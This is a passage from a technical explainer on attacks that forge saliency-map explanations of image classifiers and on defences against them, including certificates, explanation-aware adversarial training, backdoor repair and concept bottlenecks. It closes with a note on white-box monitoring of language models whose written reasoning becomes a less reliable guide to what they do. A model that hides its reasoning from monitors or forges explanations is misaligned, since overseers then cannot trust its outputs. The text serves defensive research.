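The proof uses the fact that moving the input slightly hardly changes the distribution of its noisy copies. Let $\bar m_i$ be the average importance of feature $i$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the attacker moves the input by a distance $r$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), then $\Phi^{-1}(\bar m_i)$ changes by at most $r/\sigma$. Suppose the lesion's border has an average importance of 0.9 and a nearby hair has 0.3, which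 give $\Phi^{-1}$ values of 1.28 and −0.52. In the worst case, the attack lowers the first value and raises the second by $r/\sigma$ each, so the border still ranks above the hair in importance as long as $r$ is less than $0.9\sigma$.

With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, this guarantee holds up to a distance of 0.09. The ADV² attacker could change each of 150,528 values by up to 0.031, for a total distance of up to 12. Guaranteeing the order against that attacker would require noise with a standard deviation more than 13 times the brightness range, which would destroy the photograph. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the explainer can average only a limited number of noisy copies.

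It also guarantees stability whether or not the label changes. For the skin clinic, such a certificate guarantees that the smoothed map will keep its main features even when an attacker changes the label from "melanoma" to "mole".

Noppel and Wressnegger note that many robustness proofs rely on completeness. Researchers often publish an explainer without stating which properties of this kind it satisfies, so it is hard to know which proofs apply.

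### Training the classifier on attacks

Adversarial training is meant to protect the label directly. In each round, the designer attacks the current classifier and trains it to label the altered images correctly. Boopathy and colleagues instead trained classifiers only to keep their maps stable under attack, and found that the labels became more robust as well.

In his dissertation, Noppel extends adversarial training to attacks on explanations. His method, explanation-aware adversarial training, starts with a network trained on clean data and trains it further on inputs altered to forge the explanation. He compares it with earlier methods that only stabilise explanations, and tests whether protection against one target map or one kind of attack carries over to others. A hospital needs protection that carries over, because it can't know in advance which map an attacker will choose.

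Training on forged maps takes a lot of computation because an attack on a gradient map already needs second derivatives, and the designer then has to differentiate the result again to adjust the network's weights. A method called ATEX saves time by approximating the necessary changes. It assumes that the direction that most changes the prediction is perpendicular to the one that most changes the explanation.

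Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared in March 2026, reduce the cost differently. Their explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT) attacks only the label during training, with PGD, and then penalises any change in the Grad-CAM map that the attack happened to cause. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + 0.2\, \big\lVert g(x; f) - g(x^{\mathrm{adv}}; f) \big\rVert_2 ,$$

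where KL measures how much the class probabilities differ between the clean and the attacked image. Another term rewards maps that resemble a guide image, and a third blends pairs of training images from the same class and requires sensible labels and maps for the blends.

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on eight image collections, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. The attacker used PGD for ten steps with a budget of 0.02. The table gives averages over the eight collections. Among the seven other methods, DRE, which makes maps consistent across different groups of training data, had the highest average accuracy under attack.

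| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.8% | 13.1% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 78.4% | 20.1% |
| DRE | 85.3% | 23.8% |
| EGAT | 85.7% | 56.5% |

EGAT made the labels much more robust without lowering average accuracy on clean images. But the comparison leaves out the obvious baseline, standard adversarial training with PGD. The closest substitute is EGAT without the guide image, which averaged 58.1% accuracy under attack. That is slightly better than the full method, so the guide image doesn't explain the improvement in robustness.

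Chen and colleagues report 16% extra training time per epoch. This is surprisingly little if every update includes a ten-step attack, because each step needs its own pass through the network. The baseline may be another slow method rather than ordinary training. Once trained, the network takes no more computation to run than any other ResNet-50.

Ten steps is also a mild test, since Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks for up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 0.031. When Chen and colleagues raised the budget towards 0.04, accuracy under PGD on the wildlife pictures fell to between 10% and 20%, while the accuracy of most other methods fell to about zero.

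The evidence about explanations is more mixed. Chen and colleagues measured how far the probability of the right class fell when they removed the highlighted region and when they kept only that region. With a good map, the fall should be large in the first test and small in the second. EGAT did better than ordinary training on the first test in seven of the eight collections, but worse on the second, also in seven. Its maps therefore mark regions that are necessary, but often not sufficient, for the classifier to recognise the object. Removing the guide image lowered the score on the first test in some collections and raised it in others.

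The guide image is questionable. To avoid paying people to mark the important regions, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the photograph and reward maps that are bright where the photograph is bright. A melanoma is usually darker than the skin around it, so this rule, applied literally in the skin clinic, would reward the classifier for highlighting healthy skin. Guides drawn by people worked much better in one test, raising accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8% on photographs from a different collection than the training images.

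Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that stable explanations make stable predictions. Suppose only the background of a photograph changes, by a distance $\Delta$. If the gradient with respect to the background has size $s$ and can change at a rate of at most $\kappa$, then the output changes by at most

$$s\,\Delta + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\Delta^2 .$$

With $s = 0.1$, $\kappa = 0.4$ and $\Delta = 1$, the limit is 0.3. The first term is small if the classifier ignores the background, and the second is small if its gradient map is stable. In the argument, the explanation is the gradient, but the training uses Grad-CAM. A stable Grad-CAM map doesn't guarantee a stable gradient.

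None of these tests attacked the explanation directly. Chen and colleagues illustrate the stability of their maps with three photographs of dogs, attacked with plain PGD. EGAT's maps stayed on the dogs, while the other methods' maps scattered. An attack such as ADV², which targets the label and the map together, might be more effective.

The defender's dilemma also applies to the photographs on which the attack still works. EGAT trains the network to keep the map on the object, so the attacker may get a convincing map without trying to forge one. But the attack lowered the average accuracy of EGAT networks by 29 percentage points, compared with 72 for ordinary training. If the attacker ignores the map, the clinic would therefore still accept fewer wrong labels overall with EGAT, unless its doctors were about two and a half times as likely to accept each one. A joint attacker would forge a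 convincing map in any case, so the clinic loses little by using EGAT and gains more robust labels.

### Repairing a manipulated model or input

Robust training doesn't help a hospital that buys a model from a dishonest supplier. For ordinary backdoors, the buyer can use fine-pruning, which alternates between removing little-used units and retraining the network on clean data so that it stops responding to the trigger. Noppel and Wressnegger expect this to remove backdoors that also control the explanation, but they are unsure about prediction-preserving ones, where the model's predictions are already correct and retraining on clean labels has little to fix.

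Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag designed a defence specifically for explanation-aware backdoors. According to Noppel, they replace the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages stored during training, with layers that rescale each channel using its own values. This discards some of the numbers that the attacker could have adjusted, but the buyer has to change the network's architecture.

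A hospital can also clean each photograph before classifying it. A generative model can, for instance, add noise to the image and then reconstruct it to try to remove the attacker's small changes. When Noppel and Wressnegger wrote their survey, they knew of no test of this defense against attacks on explanations. They assumed it would transfer well because such attacks need at least as much perturbation as ordinary ones. Cleaning avoids the defender's dilemma because it removes the alteration regardless of what the attacker wanted from it. But an attacker who knows the cleaning method can include it in the loss, as with a detector.

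### Are models that are interpretable by design safer?

All these defences try to improve an explanation that is computed separately from the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that an attacker can exploit any difference between the two computations. A model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, has no such difference, because the model itself serves as the explanation.

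This removes one weakness but doesn't prevent attacks on the input. The score $2a - b$ from an earlier example is fully interpretable, yet an attacker changed its prediction without changing its weights, and the reviewer received a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong decision.

Simple formulas also work badly on raw pixels, so designers often combine them with a neural network. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores the image for concepts that people understand, such as "irregular border" or "several colours", and a simple formula turns these scores into a label. People can inspect the formula, but the scores come from an ordinary neural network, which an attacker can fool with small changes to the pixels.

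Suppose such a model scores ten signs of melanoma from 0 to 1 and diagnoses melanoma if the scores total more than 5. For a borderline lesion with a total of 5.5, the attacker can lower each score by 0.06. The total falls to 4.9 and the label changes, but a dermatologist who reads 0.49 instead of 0.55 for "irregular border" would probably not object. For an obvious melanoma with a total of 8, the attacker has to lower the scores by 0.3 on average. The dermatologist can then see in the photograph that the border is more irregular than the score indicates. A highlight on the lesion gives her nothing comparable to check, so this design has an advantage in clear cases, but less of one in the borderline cases where she most needs help.

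Known attacks give little reason to assume that built-in explanations are safe. AdViT succeeded against IA-RED², even though that explainer's scores decide which parts of the image the classifier uses. Noppel also lists a 2025 attack on self-explainable models in which the attacker manipulates both the model and its input.

Large language models are not interpretable by design. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them down into understandable components. The team has now shifted its priorities towards research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity while it works.

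The team wants such monitors because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy white-box monitors.
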